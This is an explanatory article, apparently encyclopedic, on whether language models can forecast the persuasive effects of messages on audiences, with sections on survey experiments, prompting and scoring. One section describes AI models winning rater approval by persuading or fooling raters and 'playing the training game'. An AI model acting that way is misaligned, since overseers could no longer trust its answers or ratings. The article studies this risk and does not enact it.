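# Can language models forecast which messages will persuade which audiences?

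## What it means to forecast persuasion

Forecasting persuasion means predicting how much a message will change what people think or do, without seeing the results of any test on them. People do this informally when they choose a campaign leaflet, a public health slogan or the opening argument in a trial. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can make the same sort of prediction. Researchers can then check the predictions against experiments in which real people read the messages.

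Social scientists and campaigners want a cheap way to weed out weak messages before they pay to test them. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, worry that a system that can predict what will change a person's mind might use that ability against the people who check its work. How seriously to take this worry depends partly on how accurate the forecasts are.

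### How developers train a language model

In pretraining, developers collect an enormous amount of human writing and repeatedly adjust a language model until it is good at predicting the next piece of text. They score the model only on how well it predicts the text, not on truth or helpfulness. The collection includes a great deal of writing in which people try to change each other's minds, often with the replies they got.

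A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, and it continues whatever text it is given. Given the first lines of a letter to a newspaper, it will write a plausible remainder. It may follow a question with an answer or with a list of further questions, since human writing contains both.

Turning a base model into an assistant takes more training, including feedback training, which rewards the model for outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides into three steps. First, people give feedback on a set of the model's responses. Developers then use that feedback to build a reward model, a separate system that generalises from people's judgments to score responses nobody has reviewed. Finally, they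 adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

A rater is a person whose judgments are used in this process. Companies pay many raters, but a user who clicks a thumbs-up button is also a rater if the developer trains on the clicks.

### Messages, audiences and effects

A message is anything a sender presents to people to change their attitudes or behaviour, such as a paragraph, an advertisement or a post. An argument is a reason offered for a conclusion. A message may contain several arguments, or none if it only tells a story.

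*A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2022) follows the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe in defining persuasion as "a successful intentional effort at influencing another's mental state through communication", where the recipient keeps some freedom to refuse. By this definition, a leaflet that changes nobody's mind is only an attempt at persuasion. *An Unsupervised Domain-Independent Framework for Automated Detection of Persuasion Tactics in Text* (2019) similarly distinguishes the persuasive act from its uptake by the recipient, and deals only with detecting the act. Software can flag flattery or a threat in a text without any information about whether the reader was persuaded. Forecasting persuasion means predicting the uptake, that is, whether the message will influence the recipient as intended.

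What does a message actually move? Usually an attitude, which is a person's overall evaluation of something. Druckman describes it as a weighted sum:

Attitude = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is how favourably the person rates the thing on one dimension, and each w is how much that dimension matters to them. The weights add up to 1. His example is a housing development that someone expects to help the economy and harm the environment. If, to use invented numbers, they rate it +4 on the economy and −2 on the environment, and each weight is 0.5, their attitude is +1, or mildly in favour.

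A message could improve this attitude in more than one way. News that the builders will restore a wetland might raise the environmental rating from −2 to 0, which brings the attitude to +2. Or a message could make the economy seem more important without changing the person's beliefs about the wetland or the jobs. If the weights shift to 0.75 for the economy and 0.25 for the environment, the attitude rises to +2.5. Changing which considerations count, or how much they count, is called framing.

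The same sum shows why people might respond differently to the same message. The wetland news raises the environmental rating by 2 points, so it raises a person's attitude by 2 times the weight they put on the environment. The increase is 1.6 for someone whose environmental weight is 0.8 and 0.4 for someone whose weight is 0.2. An audience is a group of recipients defined by shared traits such as party, age or personality. A forecaster who tries to predict how audiences will differ in their responses is in effect guessing at ratings and weights the forecaster can't see.

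A persuasive effect is the average change in an attitude or behaviour that a message causes. Researchers measure it by comparing people who saw the message with a control group that did not. Suppose support for a policy is 50% in the control group, 54% among people who read message A and 52% among those who read message B. The persuasive effects are 4 and 2 percentage points. A model given the two texts and the control figure, but not the results, predicts 58% and 54%, or effects of 8 and 4 points.

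Whether that forecast is good depends on its use. It ranks the messages correctly, so anyone using it to choose a message would correctly choose A. But the predicted effects are twice the true ones. A campaign that sent message A to 100,000 people based on this forecast would expect 8,000 extra supporters and get 4,000, so each would cost twice as much as planned. If the model's forecasts were always double the true effects, halving them would solve the problem, but no such correction would fix a forecast that jumbled the order of the messages.

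Now split the same readers into two audiences of equal size, Democrats and Republicans. All the figures are invented.

| | Control group | Message A | Message B | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, measured | 70% | 76% | 71% | +6 | +1 |
| Republicans, measured | 30% | 32% | 33% | +2 | +3 |
| Everyone, measured | 50% | 54% | 52% | +4 | +2 |
| Everyone, forecast | 50% | 58% | 54% | +8 | +4 |

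Message A does better overall, but message B does better among Republicans. An interaction effect is the difference between a message's effects on two audiences. For message A, it is 4 points (6 minus 2). The forecast in the bottom row orders the messages correctly but does not include any interaction effects.

Knowing that most Democrats like the policy and most Republicans do not wouldn't help much either. Those are the 70% and 30% in the control column, which measure existing support, whereas a persuasive effect is how much a message changes that support. A model could learn existing support from published polls and get every control figure right without being able to identify which message to send to whom.

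### What forecasting is often confused with

People use "persuasion" loosely when they talk about what AI systems can do. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), a paper on AI agents persuading one another, uses a framework that separates the AI's roles as persuader, persuadee and judge of persuasion. A forecaster resembles the judge, except that its judgment counts as right only if it matches the measured change in real people.

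A system can write persuasive text without being able to predict which of its points will persuade people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and championship debaters, in conversations with members of the public. The paper attributes the AI systems' advantage to how quickly they supplied large quantities of information, which does not require identifying the facts that change people's minds.

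Conversely, Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages but still be able to help someone identify which existing ones are likely to be most effective. A safeguard that blocks only the writing would not prevent this.

Being persuaded is also different from forecasting persuasion. To study the persuadee, *Reasoning or Rambling?* compares an agent's answer before and after another agent tries to change it, and counts how often the agent adopts the answer the persuader wanted. A high count means the agent is easily persuaded, but it doesn't show whether the agent can predict when people will be persuaded. A doctor may be unmoved by an advertisement for a miracle diet and still correctly predict that the diet will sell.

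Researchers often obtain a forecast by using the model as a simulated respondent, which means prompting it to answer a survey question as a person with a given profile would. The profile might be a retired Republican in Ohio who has just read message B. The answer may read as though the message had persuaded the model, but it is used as a prediction about someone else, and its accuracy depends on how people with that profile actually answer.

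When a model is asked which of two messages is more convincing, its answer will sound like a forecast but may only be a judgment of the writing. Researchers have the same difficulty with human readers, and use the term perceived persuasiveness for how convincing people say a message is, as opposed to how much it changes their views. For example, a well-made case for a policy might get the highest ratings from readers whose support for the policy was already too strong to increase.

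Druckman objects to the common practice of identifying high-quality arguments by asking people which ones seem strong. He calls it a tautology, because it identifies persuasive messages by asking what people find persuasive, and it offers little insight into why they do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that studies often treat such ratings as a proxy for real-world impact, yet people may give the answer that makes them look good or may be imagining a situation they are not in. Either can make a message seem more successful than it is. A model's preference for message A over message B is therefore a forecast only if it implies the testable claim that A will raise support more than B among people who read them.

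### Why AI safety researchers ask

An answer can persuade the rater who judges it, whether or not anybody intended it to, because the answer works as a message and the rater's opinion of it is an attitude. Developers want the rating to reflect whether the answer is right, but a rater who lacks time or expertise may approve a wrong answer because it comes with a confident explanation. Training that rewards approval will then strengthen whatever produced the explanation. The concern about rater exploitation is that a model might win approval by persuading raters instead of by being right.

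Developers can avoid this problem for some tasks. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes a reward that the model receives only when an answer is correct or a program passes all its tests. Advice, essays and research plans have no answer key, so somebody has to judge them, and that judge can be persuaded.

Persuasion can be unobjectionable, as when someone clearly explains a right answer. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and "manipulation" for cases where deception replaces that process. The distinction is sensible, but measurements of persuasive effects do not capture it. A four-point gain looks the same in the data whether the reason given was sound or false. A model that forecasts effects accurately could therefore use its forecasts to persuade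 or to manipulate.

*AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, observes that raters make regular, predictable errors. A model that learns from ratings could average out random errors, but because these errors are regular, the best predictor of raters' approval also predicts their errors, including the higher scores they would give to answers that fool them.

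Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* suggests where a model might get its knowledge of people. Crude statistics of language are enough to predict text fairly well, but Cotra argues that predicting many kinds of text very well requires deeper principles, such as "intuitive psychology". Pretraining would therefore give a model knowledge about people before raters had scored any of its answers, and feedback training could then reward the model for using it. The model might learn to do what Cotra calls "playing the training game", which means looking as good as possible to the people who give the rewards and disregarding what they intended whenever that earns more reward. Her scenario concerns a hypothetical model that understands its own situation far better than the systems of 2022 did. The mild version is more familiar, and she compares it to a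 barista who acts more charming to get tips.

If she is right about pretraining, the model already has knowledge of what persuades people when feedback training starts. Skill at forecasting would make exploitation easier, but it is neither required for exploitation nor proof of it. Feedback training can reinforce persuasive habits by trial and error, without any forecasting, just as a street trader can learn which patter sells without predicting anything. And a model that ranks messages well when asked may not use that ability when it answers an ordinary question.

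The skill itself can be tested. One question is whether models can predict, before the results are in, that message A will be more persuasive than message B. Another is whether they can predict differences between audiences, such as B working better for Republicans. A third is whether either skill would give a person or a model a usable advantage.

A model could forecast the ranking and the audience differences well and still gain little. In the example, sending message A to everyone gains 4 points. Someone who knew both audiences perfectly would send A to the Democrats and B to the Republicans, for gains of 6 and 3, which average 4.5, only half a point more. Similarly, knowing what persuades a particular rater helps a model only if it leads to an answer that wins noticeably more approval than the one it would have given anyway.

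## How persuasive effects are measured and how well people predict them

To check a forecast of persuasion, researchers need to measure how the message affected the people who read it, usually with a randomized survey experiment. Many persuasive effects are smaller than the experiment's margin of error, which limits how accurate any forecaster can appear to be.

### The randomized survey experiment

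Researchers recruit participants, usually online, and ask them background questions such as their age and party. They then randomly assign each person to read one of the messages or join the control group. Afterwards, everyone answers the same question, such as how strongly they support a policy. Because assignment is random, the groups would have given about the same answers if nobody had read anything, so researchers can use the difference between the groups' answers to estimate the persuasive effect.

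A message's measured effect depends on what the control group sees, which may be nothing, a neutral text or a message already in use. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* tested four messages early in the COVID-19 pandemic. All four raised people's intentions to follow public health guidelines compared with no message, but none consistently beat a standard public health message. A forecast that the messages would "work" would therefore be correct only when the comparison is with no message.

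Researchers also have to decide whether to ask for people's opinions only after the message or both before and after it. If they ask only afterwards, they compare the groups' answers. Asking the same people twice lets them adjust for each person's starting opinion, which accounts for most of the differences between people. But people who have just stated an opinion may repeat it to seem consistent, or may guess what the researchers hope to see.

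Experiments that ask people's views before and after a message still need a control group, because people may change their answers for reasons unrelated to the message. Many experiments therefore ask twice and include a control group. Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports three experiments from late 2022 in which 4,829 Americans reported their support for a policy before and after reading a short message, while control groups read neutral, unrelated text.

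### How many people a test needs

Suppose 1,000 people read a message, another 1,000 form the control group, and about half of each group supports the policy. Even if the message does nothing, support in the two groups will differ a little by luck. The standard error, which is the typical size of that chance difference, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

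A message that truly adds 1 point is therefore very hard to detect. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if a useless message would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. An experiment of this size would have about a 7% chance of finding a significant effect for the 1-point message. To raise the chance to 80%, the usual target, the number of people in each group must be

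n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 39,000.

The 1.96 is how many standard errors a difference must reach to count as significant, and the 0.84 is the extra margin needed to detect a real effect 80% of the time. Detecting an effect of half a point would take four times as many people. Asking people before and after greatly reduces the number needed. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.9 (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship), adjusting for the first answer removes 81% of the variance, and about 7,500 people per group are enough, though that is still a lot for one message.

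Comparing two messages is just as difficult. If one is truly a point better than the other and 1,000 people read each, the worse message will come out ahead in about a third of tests, so someone who always knew which was better would still appear to be wrong that often.

Researchers who don't need to know how persuasive each message is can avoid this problem by averaging over many messages. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested 720 messages from 24 language models on 25,982 people to find out whether larger models write more persuasive messages. They had about 1,000 people per model but at most 36 per message, so their data can show how persuasive a model is on average but would be a poor test of forecasts about individual messages.

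### Why ratings are a poor substitute

Asking people how persuasive they find each message is much cheaper than measuring its effects, and campaigns often choose messages this way. In 2018 Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had both ratings and measured effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance.

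Part of the evidence for using ratings comes from Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, which combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. But this correlation compares people, and anyone choosing a message needs to compare messages. In this invented example, three people read each message, rate it and then report their attitude to the policy, using a ten-point scale for both.

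| | Ratings | Attitudes afterwards | Average rating | Average attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 4, 6, 8 | 3, 5, 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Message B | 3, 5, 7 | 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 6 |

Readers who gave higher ratings also had more favourable attitudes (a correlation of 0.83 across all six readers), perhaps because they liked the policy to begin with. But message B has the better result despite its lower ratings, so anyone who went by the ratings would wrongly choose message A.

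Whether ratings are a good measure of persuasiveness is still disputed. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, which uses ratings itself, defends them by citing a randomized trial by Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), reported in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*. Vaping prevention ads that participants found more persuasive at the start of that trial led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later, so ratings can be somewhat informative, at least for ads of this kind. But in the COVID-19 researchers' pretests, participants rated several short messages as significantly more persuasive than a control message, and the four messages then tested in a proper experiment had no consistent advantage over the standard one.

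### Attitudes and behaviour

A message that changes what people think may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Some participants chatted with an AI model instructed to persuade them to sign a real petition, on subjects ranging from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs, while a control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling. The persuasive chats raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

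The first experiment had 15 conditions, which combined five models with three kinds of persuasive instructions. Across these conditions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petitions and the effect on signatures was 0.05, so attitudes were not a good guide to behaviour. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was significantly different from zero.

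These correlations are imprecise because there were so few conditions. A result of 0.05 from 15 conditions is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The results for one strategy, supplying facts about the issue, are more convincing. In the first experiment, models instructed to use it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but the gains in signatures were almost the same (12 and 13 points). In the second, supplying facts was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for letting the model combine all the approaches.

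Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the chats changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and behaviour mainly among those who did. This may explain the mismatch, since facts can persuade a sceptic, but a supporter who hasn't got round to signing needs a different kind of encouragement.

A much larger body of evidence points the other way. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared results from 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. The versions that did better on attitudes generally did better on intentions and behaviour too. For someone choosing between two versions of a leaflet, these studies are probably a better guide than the petition experiments. The petition experiments tested conversations that ended with a request to act immediately, and in that setting it seems unsafe to assume that a correct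 forecast about attitudes will also be correct about behaviour.

### How much real messages differ

Forecasting which message will work best is useful only if some messages work better than others. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) estimated how much the effects of real political ads differ in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. They used the archive of Swayable, a company that tests ads for political campaigns. The archive covers 146 experiments from the 2018 and 2020 US elections, with 617 video ads by 51 campaigns and over 500,000 respondents. All the ads supported Democrats or attacked Republicans. The researchers analysed every experiment that met their criteria, so campaigns could not withhold unfavourable results.

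Participants in Swayable's surveys watched either a campaign ad or a public service announcement on a subject such as texting while driving, and then said how likely they were to vote for a candidate. For most surveys, Swayable kept no record of people who left after seeing an ad, so an ad that annoyed opponents into quitting would look more persuasive than it was. In the 22 surveys for which Swayable's engineers could recover full records, only about 4% of people left. The ad people saw had a significant effect on whether they finished in just one of those 22 surveys.

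Measured effects vary more than true effects because sampling error adds variation. Hewitt and colleagues estimated how much variation sampling error alone would produce and attributed the rest to real differences between ads. The table shows their estimates for vote choice, in percentage points.

| Elections | Respondents per ad | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
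| 2018 | 479 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 348 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 717 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Taking the elections and outcomes together, the standard deviation of the ads' effects was about half the average effect. Ads are therefore commonly 50% better or worse than average, which matters to a campaign planning to show an ad to millions of people. The absolute differences are tiny, though. In the presidential race, a typical ad was within about a third of a point of the average.

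Such small differences make it hard to recognise even a perfect forecaster. Call the standard deviation of true effects τ and the sampling error in each ad's average s. The highest correlation that a perfect set of forecasts could be expected to have with the measured effects is

τ / √(τ² + s²).

If 1,000 people per ad answer a yes-or-no question and all the ads share one control group, s is about 1.6 points. The ceiling is then about 0.67 if the ads' effects vary as much as those of the 2018 ads, but only about 0.21 if they vary as little as those of the 2020 presidential ads. A correlation of 0.2 could therefore come from a mediocre forecaster in the first case and a perfect one in the second.

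Hewitt and colleagues tested whether an ad's features predicted how persuasive it was. Research assistants labeled each ad for features that scholars or campaigners considered important, such as whether it was negative, whether it tried to make viewers angry and whether the speaker was an ordinary person. Out of 39 comparisons between features and effects, only one gave a significant result in the same direction in every set of elections where it was tested. In that comparison, pushier ads did more to improve people's opinion of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, but they had no consistent advantage for vote choice. The research assistants also often disagreed about which ads were pushy.

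Together, the main features explained between 0% and 32% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the elections. The 32% figure measures only how well the features fit results the researchers already had. Features associated with larger effects in 2018 were not associated with larger effects in the comparable races of 2020, so a 2020 campaign that followed the 2018 findings would probably have gained little from them.

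The same problem appears outside political ads. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, including whether to tell a story and whether to stress gains or losses. The average differences were small, and the better option in one study was not reliably better in the next.

Hewitt and colleagues recommend testing ads instead. They simulated a Senate campaign that pays $15,000 to produce each ad and $2.50 for each person in a test, and found that it would win the most votes by spending about 10% to 13% of its media budget on experiments. At that price, testing one ad on 39,000 people would cost nearly $100,000. The simulated campaigns used smaller, noisier tests, which sometimes picked the wrong ad but on average gained more votes than spending the same money on showing ads.

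### How well people predict the results

Some people may still be able to judge a particular message even though general rules fail. Political consultants sell this kind of judgment, and they can consider the wording and the current public mood, which a list of features leaves out.

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested political practitioners on 172 messages about 21 political issues, each a couple of sentences long. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* gives two examples, both about legalising marijuana. In one, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warned that legalisation would increase drug-related crime. In the other, the Marijuana Policy Project argued that the government could better spend the money on things like testing rape kits.

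The researchers measured the messages' effects in a survey experiment with 23,167 participants and 67,215 observations. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict how well the messages had worked. The practitioners made 22,763 predictions and the laypeople made 63,442. According to Cosmos, 65% of the practitioners had worked in politics for more than a decade and 91% had helped to develop political messages.

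Practitioners and laypeople both did barely better than chance at predicting the messages' effects. The practitioners' one advantage was that laypeople greatly overestimated the size of the effects. Once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners were not meaningfully better. The same was true of highly experienced practitioners and of people who considered themselves experts on the issue. Experience, expertise, sources of information and demographics did not meaningfully explain why some practitioners were more accurate than others.

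Some of this poor performance may be due to noise. The experiment averaged about 390 observations per message, so even excellent forecasts would have matched the measured effects imperfectly. Noise would also shrink any gap between practitioners and laypeople. But noise can't explain all of it. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford reports from an interview with Broockman that the experts also disagreed with one another. If they had shared a real skill, their predictions should have been similar however noisy the experiment was.

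Stafford suspects that people are bad at discounting their own reactions. Campaign staff tend to be young, progressive and very interested in politics, and they may assume that an ad that works on them will work on swing voters. This is plausible, and 72% of the practitioners in the study were Democrats. But it can't be the whole explanation, because laypeople are much more like the audience than campaign staff are, and they didn't predict any better.

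People have made better predictions in other studies. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect Americans' mask-wearing attitudes and behaviour. Their forecasts correlated with the results, and academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but all three groups overestimated the effects. Academics and practitioners may also have different strengths. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive* found that academics were better at identifying the least effective behavioural interventions, while practitioners were better at identifying the most effective ones.

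## Getting a forecast from a language model and scoring it

A language model can produce a forecast in several ways, whereas researchers simply ask a person for a number. The same model may give very different forecasts depending on how researchers ask. The choice of score also matters, because a forecast can do well on one score and badly on another.

### Simulating the experiment

One method repeats the experiment with simulated respondents. The model answers the survey question under many profiles, first with the message and then with the control text. The forecast is the average answer with the message minus the average with the control text. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) used this method on 70 US survey experiments in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, prompting OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer as representative samples of Americans would.

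The subtraction removes any error that is the same in both conditions. Suppose a message raises real support from 50% to 54% and simulated support from 60% to 64%. The simulation is 10 points too high both times, but it correctly forecasts the 4-point effect. The researcher can also group the simulated answers by party or age to get a forecast for each audience.

Errors that differ between the conditions remain, and they can easily be larger than the effect. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) traces some of them to ambiguous prompts. For example, if a message describes floods in the reader's town, the model may answer as someone whose town has flooded, while in the control condition it answers as someone who could live anywhere. The simulated effect would then include the effect of living through a flood. Random assignment prevents this in a real experiment, because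 reading a message can't change where people live. The paper proposes telling the model about the experimental design, which researchers normally hide from human participants. This improved the results for every model tested.

### Asking for the effect directly

A researcher can also describe the experiment to the model and ask how large each effect will be, without simulating people. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly asks a model to predict the conclusions of experiments in real-world settings. Asking directly takes little compute because one prompt can cover every message. The model can also draw on general knowledge, such as the fact that most persuasive effects are small.

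Models don't necessarily use that knowledge. *Automated Social Science* (2024) simulated social situations, such as two people bargaining over a mug, and asked the model directly how strongly various factors would affect the outcome. The direct predictions were on average 13.2 times larger than the effects in the simulations. The two methods are therefore not interchangeable, but no humans took part, so the study doesn't show which is more accurate.

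### Asking which message will do better

Someone who only needs to choose a message can show the model two and ask which will do better. This avoids exaggerated effect sizes, but it doesn't estimate how much better the chosen message will do.

The order of the messages can also affect the answer. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) tried this method on replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Each test pair contained one reply that had earned a "delta", which posters award to replies that change their view, and one from the same discussion that had not. The models tended to choose the second reply, and paraphrasing the replies several times before comparing them did not help.

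A simple precaution is to ask about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and treat inconsistent answers as a tie. Labruna and colleagues instead had the models score each reply separately from 1 to 10, and reworded the replies if the scores were equal. Separate scoring also takes fewer prompts when there are many messages. Scoring 100 messages takes 100 prompts, while comparing every pair takes 4,950, or 9,900 if the researcher asks in both orders.

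With either approach, the question should be about the effect on readers, not the quality of the writing.

### Choosing profiles and wording

Researchers who simulate respondents have to decide what to put in each profile. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) compares several options in a simulation of how people respond to health research ads with different themes, such as helping science or earning free groceries. One version of the prompt gives the person's demographics and a sentence about how much they trust medical institutions. Another replaces that sentence with whatever concerns the person most at the moment. This second version allows for motivation changing from day to day, which seems reasonable for a response to an ad.

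More detail in a profile helps only if it is accurate. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) tested profiles from eight sources with three models and found that the profiles needed to contain enough evidence about people's behaviour and match the target population well. When researchers had to extract demographic information from other data, mistakes put some profiles in the wrong group and made the simulation less accurate.

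The same facts can also be worded in many ways. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) identified three common formats in prompts from 47 papers. Some prompts assign the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some describe a third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and some give the information as an interviewer's questions and the person's answers. They had five models answer 100 survey questions in each format and measured how far the answers were from those of the real groups. For the most accurate model, the interview format was slightly better. When the groups were described explicitly, the average distance was 0.12 in that format, 0.14 in the other two, and 0.25 for random answers.

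Two of the five models did worse than random answers. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single answer in 88% of cases. This would be a serious problem for forecasting persuasion, because most messages shift support by only a few points. If a simulated respondent is certain of its answer, a message will usually appear either to have no effect or to change that answer completely.

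Instructions might also lead the model to exaggerate. One instruction tested in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tells the model that others will read its choice and that it should convince them the choice reflects the persona's perspective. A model trying to pass convincingly as a Republican may portray someone who is more typical of Republicans than most real ones are, and harder to persuade on a Democratic policy.

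Researchers can also ask the model to answer as the recipient or to predict what the recipient will do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tests both with Change My View. In the first person, the model played the original poster and judged whether a reply had changed "its own" view. In the third person, it predicted whether the reply had changed the poster's view. All eight models predicted fewer changes of mind in the third person. A shift like this matters a lot for a yes-or-no forecast about a single reply, but less for ranking messages, provided it lowers every message's chances by about the same amount.

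### Averaging over many prompts

Since no single wording is obviously correct, researchers can average the forecasts from many. How much this helps depends on whether different prompts produce the same errors. If each prompt's forecasts have a typical error of σ, and the errors from any two prompts have a correlation of c, the typical error after averaging k prompts is

σ × √(c + (1 − c)/k).

Suppose σ is 2 points and c is 0.5. Averaging 10 prompts reduces the error to 1.48 points, but even a million prompts would leave it at 1.41, because averaging removes the effects of particular wordings but not the errors the model makes however the question is worded.

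Using many prompts also makes it harder for researchers to report only the prompt that gave the result they liked. Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, point out that papers often don't disclose their choices of persona, framing and settings. They propose running every defensible combination and reporting how much the results vary. They do this with six models and three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters.

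### Scoring five messages

Suppose an experiment measures how much each of five messages changes support for a policy, and a model forecasts these changes without seeing the results. The figures are invented and in percentage points.

| | Measured effect | Forecast | Forecast halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Message B | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Message C | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Message D | 2 | 6 | 3 |
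| Message E | 1 | 2 | 1 |

**Correlation.** This measures how closely the forecasts and the measured effects rise and fall together. If f is a forecast, m is a measured effect, and a bar marks an average, the correlation is

r = Σ(f − f̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(f − f̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²) = 16 / √(40 × 10) = 0.8.

Halving every forecast leaves r at 0.8, so a high correlation is compatible with forecasts that are far too large.

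**Disattenuated correlation.** To allow for sampling error in the measured effects, researchers divide r by the square root of the measurements' reliability, which is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between messages. The measured effects here have a variance of 2.5. If sampling error accounts for 0.5 of it, the reliability is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, and the disattenuated correlation is

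0.8 / √0.8 ≈ 0.89.

The disattenuated correlation estimates how well the forecasts would correlate with the true effects, which is usually what a forecaster's client wants to know. It depends heavily on the estimate of reliability. If the sampling error variance were 1.0, the reliability would be 0.6 and the result would be 1.03, which is impossible for a real correlation. When measurements are this noisy, a disattenuated correlation near 1 is weak evidence that the forecaster is nearly perfect.

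The **share of pairs in the right order** is 80%. Five messages make 10 pairs, and the forecasts get two of them wrong by ranking B above A and D above C. Someone choosing between two messages will probably find this share easier to interpret than a correlation.

If forecasts and true effects follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) with a correlation of ρ, the chance of ordering a random pair correctly is

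1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0 gives 50%, or a coin toss. A correlation of 0.33 gives about 61%, and 0.61 gives about 71%. So a correlation that sounds respectable can still mean choosing the worse of two messages nearly a third of the time. These mistakes are often cheap, though, because messages with similar effects are the easiest to put in the wrong order.

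**Cohen's kappa.** Some forecasts are only a yes or no, such as whether a reply will change someone's mind. Kappa measures how often these forecasts agree with the results, after allowing for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose a campaign will use any message that adds at least 3 points. Of five messages, A, B and C pass in the measurements, and A, B, C and D pass in the forecasts. The measurements and forecasts agree on four of the five messages, or 0.8. By chance, a message would pass in both 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the time and fail in both 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.56. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.55.

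Kappa doesn't show which way the mistakes go, so Chen and colleagues also report the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The first is the share of successful arguments that the model predicts will succeed, and the second is the share of unsuccessful arguments that it predicts will succeed. In the example these are 100% (all three successful messages) and 50% (one of the two unsuccessful ones). A model that predicts success too often will have high values for both.

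**Root mean squared error (RMSE)** is a typical error in percentage points, with large errors counting extra. To calculate it, researchers square each error, average the squares and take the square root. The forecasts miss by 3, 6, 1, 4 and 1 points, so the RMSE is √(63/5) ≈ 3.5. Predicting no effect for every message would have given a lower RMSE of 3.3, even though the model ordered 80% of the pairs correctly.

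Halving the forecasts removes most of this error. It reduces the RMSE to 0.9, compared with 1.4 for predicting the average effect of 3 points every time, so the halved forecasts contain useful information about the differences between messages. For a fair test, researchers should estimate the multiplier from earlier experiments, because choosing it to fit these five results would make the model look more accurate than it is.

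Halving the forecasts also lowers kappa, from 0.55 to 0.17, because message C falls below the 3-point cutoff while D still meets it. The halved forecasts are much closer to the truth, but kappa reflects only which side of the cutoff they fall on.

*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) suggests another score, the equivalent sample size, which is the amount of human data an ordinary statistical method would need in order to predict as well as the language model. It can help people decide whether to use a model or collect the data.

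### When a high correlation comes from pooling

A correlation across several unrelated experiments can be high even if the model is useless at choosing messages. Suppose one experiment tests messages about an obscure zoning rule, where people are easily persuaded, and another tests messages about abortion, where they are not.

| | Measured effect | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning, message 1 | 10 | 12 |
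| Zoning, message 2 | 11 | 10 |
| Zoning, message 3 | 12 | 11 |
| Abortion, message 1 | 1 | 3 |
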